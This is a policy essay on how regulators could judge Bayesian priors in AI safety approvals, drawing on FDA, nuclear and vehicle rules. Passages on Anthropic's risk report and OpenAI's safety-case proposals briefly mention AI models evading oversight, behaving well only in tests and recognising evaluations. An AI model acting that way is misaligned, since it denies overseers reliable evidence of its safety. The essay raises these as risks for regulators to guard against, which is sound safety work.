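Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor knows no more than the judge and cannot hide what he finds. A developer, however, often has a good idea of whether its system is safe before it applies. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, asks how strict a test should be in that case. An applicant pays c for a trial and gains b from approval. If it knows that its product is bad, the trial is worth running only if the chance of a false pass (the Type I error rate), multiplied by b, exceeds c. The regulator can therefore deter such applicants by keeping that rate below c/b.

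This rule needs no prior for the product's quality. Tetenov argues that people can invent bad proposals almost without limit, so a regulator may reasonably plan for most of the proposals it receives to be bad. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) puts the ratio at around 15% for an average phase 3 drug trial.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) shows that whether a company seeks approval for an ineffective drug can depend on the profit from approval. In its example, a trial costs $10 million, and the test approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying, so it does not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56%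 of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

They also compare simplified versions of the FDA's standards, assuming that the trials cost $50 million and that an approved drug earns $10 billion. On average, a company that submitted a placebo would lose $44 million if the FDA required two successful trials, but gain $444 million if one success out of two were enough.

In practice, applicants are seldom certain. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, consider a company with a private prior. The regulator cannot simply ask for this prior, because the company may misreport it, but the decision to pay for a trial reveals something about it. Let C be the cost of the trial, R the reward for approval and τ the Type I error rate. The argument has three steps:

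- A company that expects to at least break even must believe that its chance of approval is C/R or more.
- The chance that its product is bad and still passes is at most τ.
- Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of approvals that are mistakes:

P(bad | approved) ≤ τR/C.

With τ at a quarter of C/R, at most 25% of approvals are mistakes. The probabilities here are the company's own, but even if companies have mistaken beliefs or none at all, the share of false approvals stays within the bound as long as companies do not lose money as a group.

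AI testing weakens this deterrent because automated tests are cheap. In a separate invented case, a series of tests costs $100,000 and approval is worth $100 million. The Type I error rate would have to be below 0.001 to make applying unprofitable for a developer with an unsafe model. If the limit on the failure rate is 0.005 and no failures are allowed, this requires 1,379 tests. Money already spent on training does not deter the developer, who has spent it whether or not they apply. Liability for harm does, because it makes approval of an unsafe model less profitable. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) notes that a regulator who does not know applicants' priors can draw conclusions about false approvals only if applicants' actions reveal information. An application reveals very little when applying costs almost nothing.

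Testing one more checkpoint adds little to what a developer has already spent, which also strengthens the case for correcting for repeated attempts. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus argue in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* that such corrections are appropriate to the extent that research costs do not rise with the number of hypotheses.

### Letting the developer bet on its own prior

The method in the 2022 paper by Bates and colleagues also lets a regulator use the developer's beliefs without trusting them. It scores evidence with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 if the product is bad, so a bad product is unlikely to get a high score.

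In the invented example, suppose the developer believes its new model's failure rate is 0.001, while the regulator's limit is 0.005. The score starts at 1. Each clean test multiplies it by 0.999/0.995, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.005, or 0.2. After 300 clean tests, the score is 3.3. If the regulator requires a score of 20, a model at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of reaching it, even if the developer watches the score and stops at the best moment. With no failures, the developer needs 747 tests to reach 20.

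A more confident developer could bet that its model never fails. It would then need only 598 clean tests, but a single failure would permanently reduce the score to zero. The developer's belief affects how fast a good model passes but not the 5% limit on the chance that a bad one passes, so an exaggerated belief mainly hurts the developer.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the idea to rewards given in stages. The regulator announces rewards for reaching certain scores. A bad product reaches a score of *a* with probability at most 1/*a*, so a reward of *r* at that score is worth at most *r*/*a* on average to the product's owner. The regulator must keep the sum of these amounts at or below the cost of entry. Suppose entry costs $10 million. The regulator could offer a limited release worth $20 million at a score of 4,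 and a wider release worth another $100 million at a score of 20, because 20/4 + 100/20 = 10.

This method does not count the 2,000 tests of the previous model, so it avoids the dispute over the prior but requires more new tests. The regulator still needs a prior when new tests are too expensive or the limit is too low.

### The developer, a panel or the regulator

The FDA leaves it to the company to propose a prior and justify every detail of it in the trial protocol. The company should also compare a complex design with simpler ones, so that reviewers can see what the borrowing adds. This gives the work to the party with the most information, and a developer that has to defend its assumptions in writing may discover weak ones. But reviewers start from the developer's choice of data and model, and have to find the faults themselves.

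For example, an association of nuclear reactor owners built priors for the failure rates of portable emergency equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had Idaho National Laboratory check the work. The laboratory repeated the association's calculations, tried two alternative priors and documented several issues. A regulator without staff or contractors who can do this would largely have to trust the developer's calculations.

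An independent panel has no direct stake in approval, and it can include people who know the relevant failures better than the developer's or the regulator's statisticians. However, a panel learns about the model mainly from the developer. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI models also work for the companies that build them, used to work for them or hope to. The regulator would have to choose the members and decide what they see, because otherwise the developer would still influence the prior through the panel.

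The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses priors that the plant under assessment does not choose. Its Mitigating Systems Performance Index tracks how reliably a reactor's safety equipment, such as emergency pumps and generators, works. A single plant has too few failures for a precise estimate, so the index combines the plant's own record with a prior built from industry-wide data. Eide and Zeek, in *Mitigating Systems Performance Index Baselines*, compared the recommended baseline values with industry data from 1999 to 2001 and found that they appeared accurate. The NRC's *Independent Verification of the Mitigating Systems Performance Index (MSPI) Results* describes a further check at pilot plants. Industry averages also need updating, and Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt (2021) updated those for US plants with data up to 2020. In Switzerland, the Leibstadt nuclear plant must also combine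 generic industry data with its own, according to Kasperek, who works there.

A common prior prevents applicants from picking favourable ones and makes their results comparable. But it does not distinguish careless operators from careful ones until their own data show the difference. It can also be more lenient than it looks. A standard choice in nuclear risk analysis sets the prior's average to the industry's average failure rate and otherwise assumes as little as possible. Suppose an AI regulator used this method in the invented example and the industry average was 0.005, exactly at the limit. The prior would be close to Beta(0.5, 99.5), which puts most of its probability on rates well below its average. The new model would have a 68% probability of meeting the limit before any test and slightly over 95% after 300 tests without a failure, which is enough to pass.

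AI regulators also lack the data for such a prior. US reactors use many similar pumps and generators, and the plants report failures to a shared industry database. The NRC can publish averages from it without revealing individual plants' reports. AI developers would need a similar arrangement, with common definitions of failure. Even then, a few companies with fast-changing models would provide far fewer comparable cases. For now, a regulator could more easily set a cautious default prior and require developers to justify any departure from it.

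### Structured expert elicitation

When records are missing, a panel has to estimate. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures that turn experts' knowledge into a probability distribution while limiting the influence of confident speakers and careless guesses. If a company uses it to decide how much to borrow, the FDA asks the company to consult the agency first and to fix the method in advance. The FDA refers companies to *Uncertain Judgements*, a 2006 book by O'Hagan and colleagues.

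O'Hagan also helped develop SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework. A facilitator gives all the experts the same summary of the evidence and trains them in expressing uncertainty. Each expert then privately gives estimates, such as a value that the unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below and a range that probably contains it. The facilitator shows the group the resulting probability curves, and the experts explain their differences. They then agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The procedure exposes the reasons behind each estimate, but a persuasive expert can still influence the whole group.

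Roger Cooke's method replaces the discussion with a test of the experts. Besides the real question, each expert answers calibration questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, giving a median and a 90% range for each. Experts get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true answer about 90% of the time. Suppose two experts each answer 20 calibration questions. The first expert's ranges contain 18 of the true answers, with both the hits and the misses split evenly above and below the medians, which gives the maximum calibration score of 1. The second expert's ranges contain only 10, split just as evenly, which gives a score of about 0.0001. The second expert therefore has almost no influence on the result, regardless of seniority.

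In the invented example, a regulator could ask engineers how many times higher or lower the new model's failure rate might be than the old model's, which is easier for them than choosing a discount factor. Unpublished results from earlier pairs of models would make good calibration questions, though an expert who predicted those results well might still do badly on a new model trained differently.

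There is some evidence that AI experts are poorly calibrated. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake in its forecast for its simulated company network. Both errors were about what models can do, and they provide little direct evidence about how often models fail. But if a safety case rests on a lack of dangerous capabilities, experts who underestimate progress will propose too favourable a prior. The panel's answers therefore need the same checks as a developer's.

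### Sceptical priors and a range of priors

A sceptical prior gives a low probability to very favourable results. The FDA suggests using one when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is unlikely to be much better than the existing one. Such priors have not been standard in drug development. If the data are analysed several times during a trial, a sceptical prior makes it harder to claim success early, because it offsets lucky results at the start.

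The AI counterpart is a new model whose predecessors developed a problem as they became more capable. In the invented example, a sceptic might use Beta(2, 198), which has an average failure rate of 0.01, twice the limit. The table compares this prior with the uniform prior and with several weights for the 2,000 old tests.

| Prior | Probability of meeting the limit before testing | Same probability after 0 failures in 300 |
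|---|---|---|
| Sceptical, Beta(2, 198) | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| Uniform | 0.005 | 0.78 |
| Old tests at a weight of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Old tests at 0.23 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Old tests at 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Old tests at full weight | 0.997 | 0.999 |

The uniform prior starts with a much lower probability that the system meets the limit than the sceptical prior does, but ends with a higher one. This is because the sceptical prior puts much more of its probability just above the limit, where a system can easily pass 300 tests without a failure. The confirmation measure depends on the prior for the same reason. Under the sceptical prior, it would take 748 clean tests to reach a probability of 0.95. A regulator who wants a strict check should therefore look at how a prior spreads its probability across failure rates, since a low starting probability does not guarantee a cautious result.

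The FDA asks companies to repeat their analysis with a range of reasonable priors, but a developer that chooses the range can keep it narrow. If it proposed a weight of 0.5 and tried only 0.4 and 0.6, the model would pass every time. A regulator can prevent this by setting both ends of the range itself, for example with a sceptical prior at one end and the developer's proposal at the other. If the model passes at both ends, the dispute over the prior does not affect the decision. If it passes only at the developer's end, as it does here, the decision depends on the prior, and the regulator needs to examine that prior further.

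### Checks for prior-data conflict

Another check is for prior-data conflict, which can also affect industry priors. O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data* repeats Ma and colleagues' caution that analysts should check an industry prior against a plant's own data before combining them. The FDA wants companies to simulate different degrees of conflict before the trial and to report any conflict afterwards.

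A simple version calculates the probability, under the prior, of a result at least as bad as the observed one. With full borrowing in the invented example, the prior gives these figures for 300 tests of the new model:

| Failures in 300 tests | Probability of at least this many, if the prior is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 3 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.01% |

Three failures would be a clear warning, but the model would still pass with full borrowing. The conflict check therefore detects a problem that would not be visible in the posterior.

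The actual result, no failures, raises no warning because it has a probability of 66% under this prior, but it is weak evidence that the prior is right. If the new model's true failure rate were 0.005, five times the rate observed in the old model, it would fail three or more of 300 tests only 19% of the time, so the check would usually miss a prior that was wrong by a factor of five. Wide priors are even harder to contradict. With the old tests at a weight of 0.1, three or more failures have a probability of 27% and would be unremarkable. Before treating the absence of a warning as reassuring, a regulator should therefore ask how often the check would detect an error large enough to matter.

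### Tipping-point analysis

A reverse-Bayes analysis starts with the conclusion and calculates which priors would lead to it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis calculates the posterior from a given prior. The European Medicines Agency lists this kind of check in its concept paper under "credibility analyses", with tipping-point analysis as an example. The tipping point is the assumption at which the decision changes, such as the weight of 0.542 below which linagliptin would not have met its criterion in children.

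In the invented example, if the old tests carry a weight of δ, the posterior after 300 clean tests of the new model is

Beta(1 + 2δ, 301 + 1,998δ).

The analyst raises δ from zero until the probability of a failure rate below 0.005 reaches the pass mark of 0.95, which happens at about δ = 0.23. At that value, the old record counts for as much as roughly 470 new tests, more than one and a half times the number the developer ran on the new model.

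The weight also has an upper limit. At about 0.46, the old tests alone reach 0.95, so the new model could pass without any tests of its own. A developer that wants its new tests to matter has to defend a weight between 0.23 and 0.46.

The regulator can now ask whether 0.23 is defensible, which is easier than choosing a weight from scratch. Engineers can dispute the weight more easily when it is expressed as a claim about failure rates. At 0.23, the prior gives about a 1 in 8 chance that the new model's failure rate is above 0.006, six times the rate observed in the old model. The weight may be reasonable or even cautious if the developer has compared earlier pairs of models and found such increases to be much rarer, but it is too high if several of those pairs showed increases of this size. The sixfold rise in the odds of an attack between two OpenAI models makes this a serious concern, although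 one pair is not enough to establish how often such increases occur.

A developer can do the same calculation before it proposes a prior. It may expect no failures in 300 tests, find that a weight of 0.23 would be just enough, and then write a justification for 0.25. Fixing the prior in advance does not prevent this, because the developer needs only a good guess at the result. A regulator could reduce the temptation by agreeing on the weight before deciding the number of new tests.

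### Evidence the developer never disclosed

All these checks rely on the evidence the developer submits. Suppose the developer proposes a weight of 0.3 and reports 2 failures in 2,000 old tests. The posterior probability is 0.966 and the model passes. If the developer had left out a third failure, the correct figure would be 0.947 and the model would not pass. The conflict check would find nothing wrong, because no failures in 300 tests is unsurprising with either record. The tipping-point analysis would give the wrong tipping point because it would start from the wrong count.

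The developer may have omitted results without meaning to mislead. Staff may have dismissed the third failure as a fault in the test software, or left out another series of tests because nobody thought it relevant. Rescoring old results to match the new tests creates a similar risk. The FDA recommends considering such reanalysis when two studies measured different things, but warns that it can fit the analysis to lucky results. If a developer tries four scoring rules and submits the one with the fewest failures, the prior will partly reflect luck, and reviewers who see only the final rule cannot detect this.

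The checks also miss errors that the developer, the panel and the regulator share. If they all believe that a kind of failure cannot occur, none of them will include it in a prior or test for it.

The result without borrowing, 0.78 in this case, does not depend on the old record, so omissions from that record cannot distort it. It can still be distorted if the developer leaves out new tests, including any series it ran and abandoned. To find missing evidence, a regulator needs information from outside the calculation, which it can get by, for example, comparing the submission with dated test logs or running the old model again.

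## What current AI law lets regulators ask for, and what a submission should disclose

A regulator can compare a developer's submission with dated test logs only if the law gives it access to those logs. As of December 2026, developers of AI systems face four kinds of legal duty in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and only the duty to obtain approval lets a regulator stop a release in advance:

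- Duties to publish apply in California under a law known as SB 53, and in New York from January 2027 under the RAISE Act.
- Duties to report to an authority are the core of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The state laws also contain some.
- A duty to undergo independent audits begins in Illinois in 2028 under SB 315.
- Duties to obtain approval apply to medical devices and automated vehicles that contain AI. None of the laws above imposes one on general-purpose models.

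### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the models' systemic risks. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

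The Act contains little about statistics, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, contains more. Companies may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory normally has to give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, which safety margins it applied, and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to agree.

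Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may choose the format. A probability distribution, a risk score and a matrix of likelihood and severity are all acceptable, and the estimate can be in numbers or words. A company could therefore comply by submitting either a posterior distribution or the word "moderate".

The code is stricter about the evaluations. They must be reproducible and have both internal validity, meaning the results are true of the test setting, and external validity, meaning the results are a usable guide to behaviour elsewhere. The safety margin has to allow for uncertainty in the assessment, for example because the evaluators may not have brought out everything the model can do or because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past. A developer could address past accuracy by reporting how often its predictions about earlier models came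 true, and a regulator would need the same record to judge a prior.

The code also allows a simple form of borrowing, in which a company treats a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through a full assessment. The company may do this if it expects no materially different risk scenarios, the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of the relevant capabilities, and the company knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. It may then, for example, skip independent external evaluation.

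This rule has no discount factor, so the earlier assessment counts either in full or not at all. Quick benchmarks, like checks for prior-data conflict, can also miss a real difference between models, so the AI Office could ask a company that uses the rule how large a difference its benchmarks would have detected.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a report summarising their risk assessments with each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

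SB 53 sets no pass mark, sample size or method for calculating uncertainty. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that published a posterior probability of 0.95 might therefore have to defend the prior behind it, but only after release.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the law closer to California's. From January 2027, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them.

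Illinois's audits could give an outside auditor access to the evidence behind a prior, but whether the auditor examines the prior depends on the audit's scope. An auditor who only checks that a developer followed its own framework could approve the paperwork without asking why the developer chose a particular discount factor.

Two further California bills concern the people who do this work. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes them on behalf of OpenAI, where he is chief global affairs officer. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would create a register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence and accountability. Both had passed the legislature by 9 September 2026 and were on their way to the governor. Lehane does not describe a standard for statistical evidence in either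 bill, but a designating body could require assessors to be able to review a Bayesian analysis.

Lehane writes that AI companies still largely set their own rules for the most serious risks, and asks Congress for mandatory national requirements with common testing and independent assessment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026) reported a further OpenAI proposal to make companies prove that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to exceed a set level of capability. OpenAI left open who would enforce this and what role governments would have. The proposal would amount to approval only if someone outside the company had to accept the proof.

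### AI systems that already need authorisation

Regulators of devices and vehicles can refuse permission, so they can also refuse a prior. They take different kinds of evidence:

| System | Who decides | Main evidence | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled medical device, US | FDA | Performance tests and, for some devices, clinical trials | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, or reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
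| Automated vehicle, UK | Transport secretary | The company's safety case, tests and checks on the company | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| Fully automated vehicle, EU | National approval authority | Documents, audit of safety management, simulation, track and road tests | No unreasonable risk compared with similar transport |
| Automated lane keeping, UN Regulation 157 | National approval authority | Documents, audit, track and road tests | No unreasonable risk; comparison with a competent and careful driver |

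The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials already applies to medical devices. A manufacturer of tumour-detection software could propose a prior based on results from an earlier version, and would have to show that those results are relevant. Many such manufacturers instead test their software on past scans and report how many tumours it found and how many healthy patients it wrongly flagged, with confidence intervals. The guidance addresses clinical trials, but its questions about where a prior comes from and how much it influences the result would apply to these tests too.

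For software that keeps changing, the FDA also has a procedure called a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, the tests it will run after each one and the results it will require. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan could also set how much weight earlier test results keep after each type of change.

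In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created the authorisation system, but the government does not expect to implement it fully until the second half of 2027. The EU has approved fully automated vehicles under Regulation 2022/1426 since 2022, and this regulation comes closest to a numerical limit. It suggests that one fatality per 10 million hours of operation could be an acceptable rate at market entry, and lets manufacturers justify another measure. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this rate, from driving alone, would take about 30 million hours without a fatality, or more than eight years for a fleet of 1,000 vehicles each driving ten hours a day.

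The EU regulation therefore allows other evidence. A manufacturer can use simulations if it shows they are credible, for example by comparing them with physical tests. The authority also audits how the company manages safety, and after approval the manufacturer has to report how the vehicles perform in service. A broader draft UN regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party endorsed in January 2026, requires manufacturers to present a safety case.

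The vehicle rules do not prescribe a prior or a required posterior probability, but an authority still has to combine simulations, audits and road tests into one decision. Without a stated method, it does so by judgement. It could ask the manufacturer to state the effective sample size of its simulations, meaning how much driving they are supposed to replace.

### OpenAI's documents

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets SB 53 and the EU code. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sorts models into tiers by capability. A model in the highest cyber tier could, for instance, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

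OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm for all these risks except manipulation, where its methods are still at an early stage. The framework contains no such estimates and states no prior or posterior probability. Its sources of evidence include "insights from other deployed models", which would serve as an informal prior, but OpenAI does not explain how much weight it gives them. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

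The framework describes one safety margin. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. This follows the same principle as presuming a system unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. But OpenAI does not state how confident it must be to rule out a dangerous capability, so two reviewers with the same test results could apply the margin differently.

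OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

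Several of the proposals would still help someone checking a prior. Developers would store transcripts of their AI agents' actions where nobody can edit them afterwards. They would also track how often a model detects that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the safety case, and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

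By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released to the public. A company advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This resembles approval in stages, but the company's own bodies give the approval.

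### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader cannot tell from the labels whether the estimated risk doubled or increased 100-fold.

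In the report, Anthropic divides the expected harm into several terms, for example according to whether it already knows of a type of misalignment and whether the behaviour appears everywhere or only in certain situations. It then writes each term as a product of probabilities. It rates these terms in words such as "low" and "somewhat low", so nobody outside the company can repeat the multiplication.

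Part of the argument works like an informative prior. Anthropic reasons that its new models are unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment because earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed none. This treats the models as roughly exchangeable for this kind of failure. But Anthropic does not quantify how much the new models' greater capability should reduce the weight of the earlier evidence, so a reviewer has no figure to dispute.

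The reasoning also holds only if Anthropic would have noticed such misalignment in the earlier models. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be able to evade its oversight. If that is wrong, the earlier models' clean record is weak evidence, and the same error would affect the assessment of the new ones. The possibility that models can evade oversight needs its own probability, as does the possibility that they behave well only in tests.

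### The FDA's documentation list applied to AI

Section VIII of the FDA's 2026 draft lists what a drug company should submit before and after a Bayesian trial. An AI developer could use most of the list, with some changes:

| FDA item | AI version | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Full description of the prior and the data behind it | Formula, parameters and test counts for every earlier model used | Direct transfer |
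| Reason for borrowing, including whether alternatives are feasible | Cost and time of running more new tests instead | Transfer with changes |
| Every source used or excluded, with reasons | All evaluations of earlier models and checkpoints, including abandoned ones | Transfer with changes |
| Discount method and the reason for its settings | Discount factor, with a record of how failure rates changed between earlier versions | Transfer with changes |
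| Influence of the prior, and plan for prior-data conflict | Effective sample size, and what happens if the new model does worse than expected | Direct transfer |
| Success criterion for each main question | Risk limit, pass mark and number of checkpoints the developer may submit | Transfer with changes |
| Simulations, with their code | Error rates at several true failure rates, allowing for similar test items | Transfer with changes |
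| Sensitivity results | Results under other priors and without borrowing | Direct transfer |
| Analysis code, software versions and random seeds | The same, plus the exact model version, prompts, tools and saved transcripts | Transfer with changes |
| Deviations from the plan | Any change to the model, tests or scoring after the developer filed the plan | Transfer with changes |
| Early submission, so that the agency can comment before the trial | No authority reviews the prior for a general-purpose model before testing | No counterpart |

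Disclosing excluded evidence will probably take the most work. A drug company can usually list its earlier trials, because each one required a protocol and patients. An AI developer may run thousands of small tests, many of them automated, and a full list would be too long to review. The regulator could instead ask for an index that an auditor can sample, with full details only for tests of the failure in question. The developer would have to define which tests fall into that group before looking at the results.

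The developer also needs a different argument for borrowing, because a shortage of cheap automated tests rarely justifies it. For expensive tests, such as attacks by specialists, the developer should state how much each one costs and how long it takes.

Reproducing the calculation is easy for a simple count of failures but harder for hierarchical models of groups of similar test items. Statisticians usually fit these models with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior by drawing a long series of random values. The FDA warns that this method can miss part of the posterior. It therefore asks for the number of draws and separate series, the checks that the series agree, and the random seeds. These requirements apply to AI without changes.

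The seeds let a reviewer reproduce the analysis but not necessarily the tests, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and the developer may have changed the surrounding software since. Saved transcripts let the reviewer rescore the original answers. The developer should also keep the tested version of the model so the reviewer can run new tests on it.

The FDA list's item on deviations concerns changes to the computer settings used for the calculation. The AI version goes further, because the more important deviations in AI testing are a new scoring rule, a discarded batch of tests, or extra training after a bad result. The developer should give the date and reason for each, and the result under the original plan if it can still calculate one.

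An AI submission also needs some items that have no equivalent in the list. The developer should state how it scored cheating, which safeguards were on, how much effort it put into bringing out the model's abilities, and how often the model showed signs of recognising a test.

For the invented example, suppose the developer gives the 2,000 old tests a weight of 0.3. The main entries in its submission would then be short:

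- The prior is Beta(1.6, 600.4). It gives a probability of 0.87 that the new model meets the limit before any new tests.
- The prior borrows the equivalent of 600 tests, twice the number of new ones.
- To pass, the posterior probability of a failure rate below 0.005 must exceed 0.95. With 300 tests, this means no failures.
- A model exactly at the limit would pass 22% of the time, and a model with a failure rate of 0.001 would pass 74% of the time.
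- The new model had no failures, so the posterior probability is 0.966. It would be 0.78 without borrowing, and the decision changes if the weight falls below about 0.23.

These entries show that the model passes only because of the old tests, so the regulator can concentrate on the reasons for the weight of 0.3 and the records behind the 2 failures in 2,000.

### Fixing the prior while the model is changing

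The FDA wants to see the plan for a Bayesian trial during the design stage, so its staff can comment before the trial begins. By then the company has usually settled the drug's composition. But an AI developer may keep training its model until shortly before release, so the model it describes in an early plan may not be the one it tests. If the developer files the prior only when the model is final, it may already have seen internal results that show which prior would be enough for approval.

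One solution is for the developer and the regulator to agree on a rule for setting the prior, instead of a single prior, before the last stage of training. For example, the old tests could get a weight of 0.3 if the developer changes only the safeguards, 0.1 if it trains the model further, and 0 if it starts from a new base model. The developer would then apply the rule to whatever changes it made. These weights are invented, and the real ones would need evidence from earlier pairs of versions.

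Under such a rule, a developer could still retrain the model late to fix a problem, but it would have to replace some of the old evidence with new tests. With a weight of 0.1, the 300 clean tests in the example give a posterior probability of only 0.89, and the developer would need about 470 clean tests to reach 0.95. The regulator would need to define each type of change clearly, because the developer would have an incentive to describe further training as a minor adjustment.

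OpenAI's internal reviews could be suitable times to agree on the rule. Its guidelines call for safety documentation before a training run continues, and later reviews come before internal use and public release. At each point, the developer could file how much weight evidence from the current stage will carry in the next. For example, before employees start using the model, it could decide how much evidence from internal use will count in the review for public release.

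If no regulator will review the plan in advance, the developer can at least prove that it wrote the plan before testing. To do this, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the plan before testing starts. The hash is a short code calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the code, and any change to the text would produce a different code. When the developer releases the plan after testing, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan hasn't changed.

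A hash does not show how many plans the developer wrote, so a developer could file ten hashes for ten different weights and later reveal only the plan that led to approval. To prevent this, a public register would need to link every plan to a particular model, and the developer would have to reveal all of the plans after the decision. A developer could still write a plan after running tests in secret, so the register would need to be paired with dated test logs.

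### What a developer can publish

In drug regulation, companies register a trial before they publish its details. In the United States, sponsors must publicly register most drug trials beyond phase 1 within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. When they later submit results, they include the protocol and the statistical analysis plan, and may redact trade secrets from them. A prior in the analysis plan would therefore normally become public only after the trial.

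AI developers already publish safety documents with parts removed. SB 53 allows a company to redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security or the public. The company must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material, and keep the full text for five years. Signatories of the EU code give the AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some, and are allowed to publish a summary instead of the full report.

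In its April 2026 risk update on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for redaction. An internal review team and the company's technical staff more broadly can read the removed text, and Anthropic planned to show it to some external reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This gives outsiders some check on the redactions, although Anthropic chooses which of them see the text.

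A developer could publish most of the numbers in a Bayesian submission while revealing little about how it trained the model or how anyone could misuse it. These include the prior, its effective sample size, the discount factor, the success criterion, the failure counts, the sensitivity results and the number of checkpoints tested. Test questions about biological weapons, working attacks on safeguards, and transcripts that contain either would go only to the regulator or to assessors with suitable security.

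Detailed failure rates need more care. If a table shows that a safeguard fails far more often for one type of request than for others, attackers can use it to find the weak point. The developer could publish a total for a broader category and give the regulator the separate figures. Because a total can hide a result that would fail on its own, an auditor should confirm that every narrower category met its limit.

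The reasons for the discount factor are the hardest part to publish, because to justify a weight of 0.3 the developer has to explain how the new model's training differed from the old model's, and companies guard that information closely. The developer could publish the general type of each change and the differences in failure rate between earlier versions, while an independent assessor examined the full explanation and published an opinion on the weight. Readers would then have to trust the assessor instead of the developer, so AB 1405's rules on independence would matter.

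A published number has limited value if no one can check it. OpenAI has proposed basing its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and has released figures for its own models. InfoCom reports that these figures come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that such figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders would also be unable to verify a published posterior if the developer withheld both the analysis code and the test records. Releasing the code with the failure counts would let anyone repeat the calculation, and giving the regulator the transcripts would let it check the counts.
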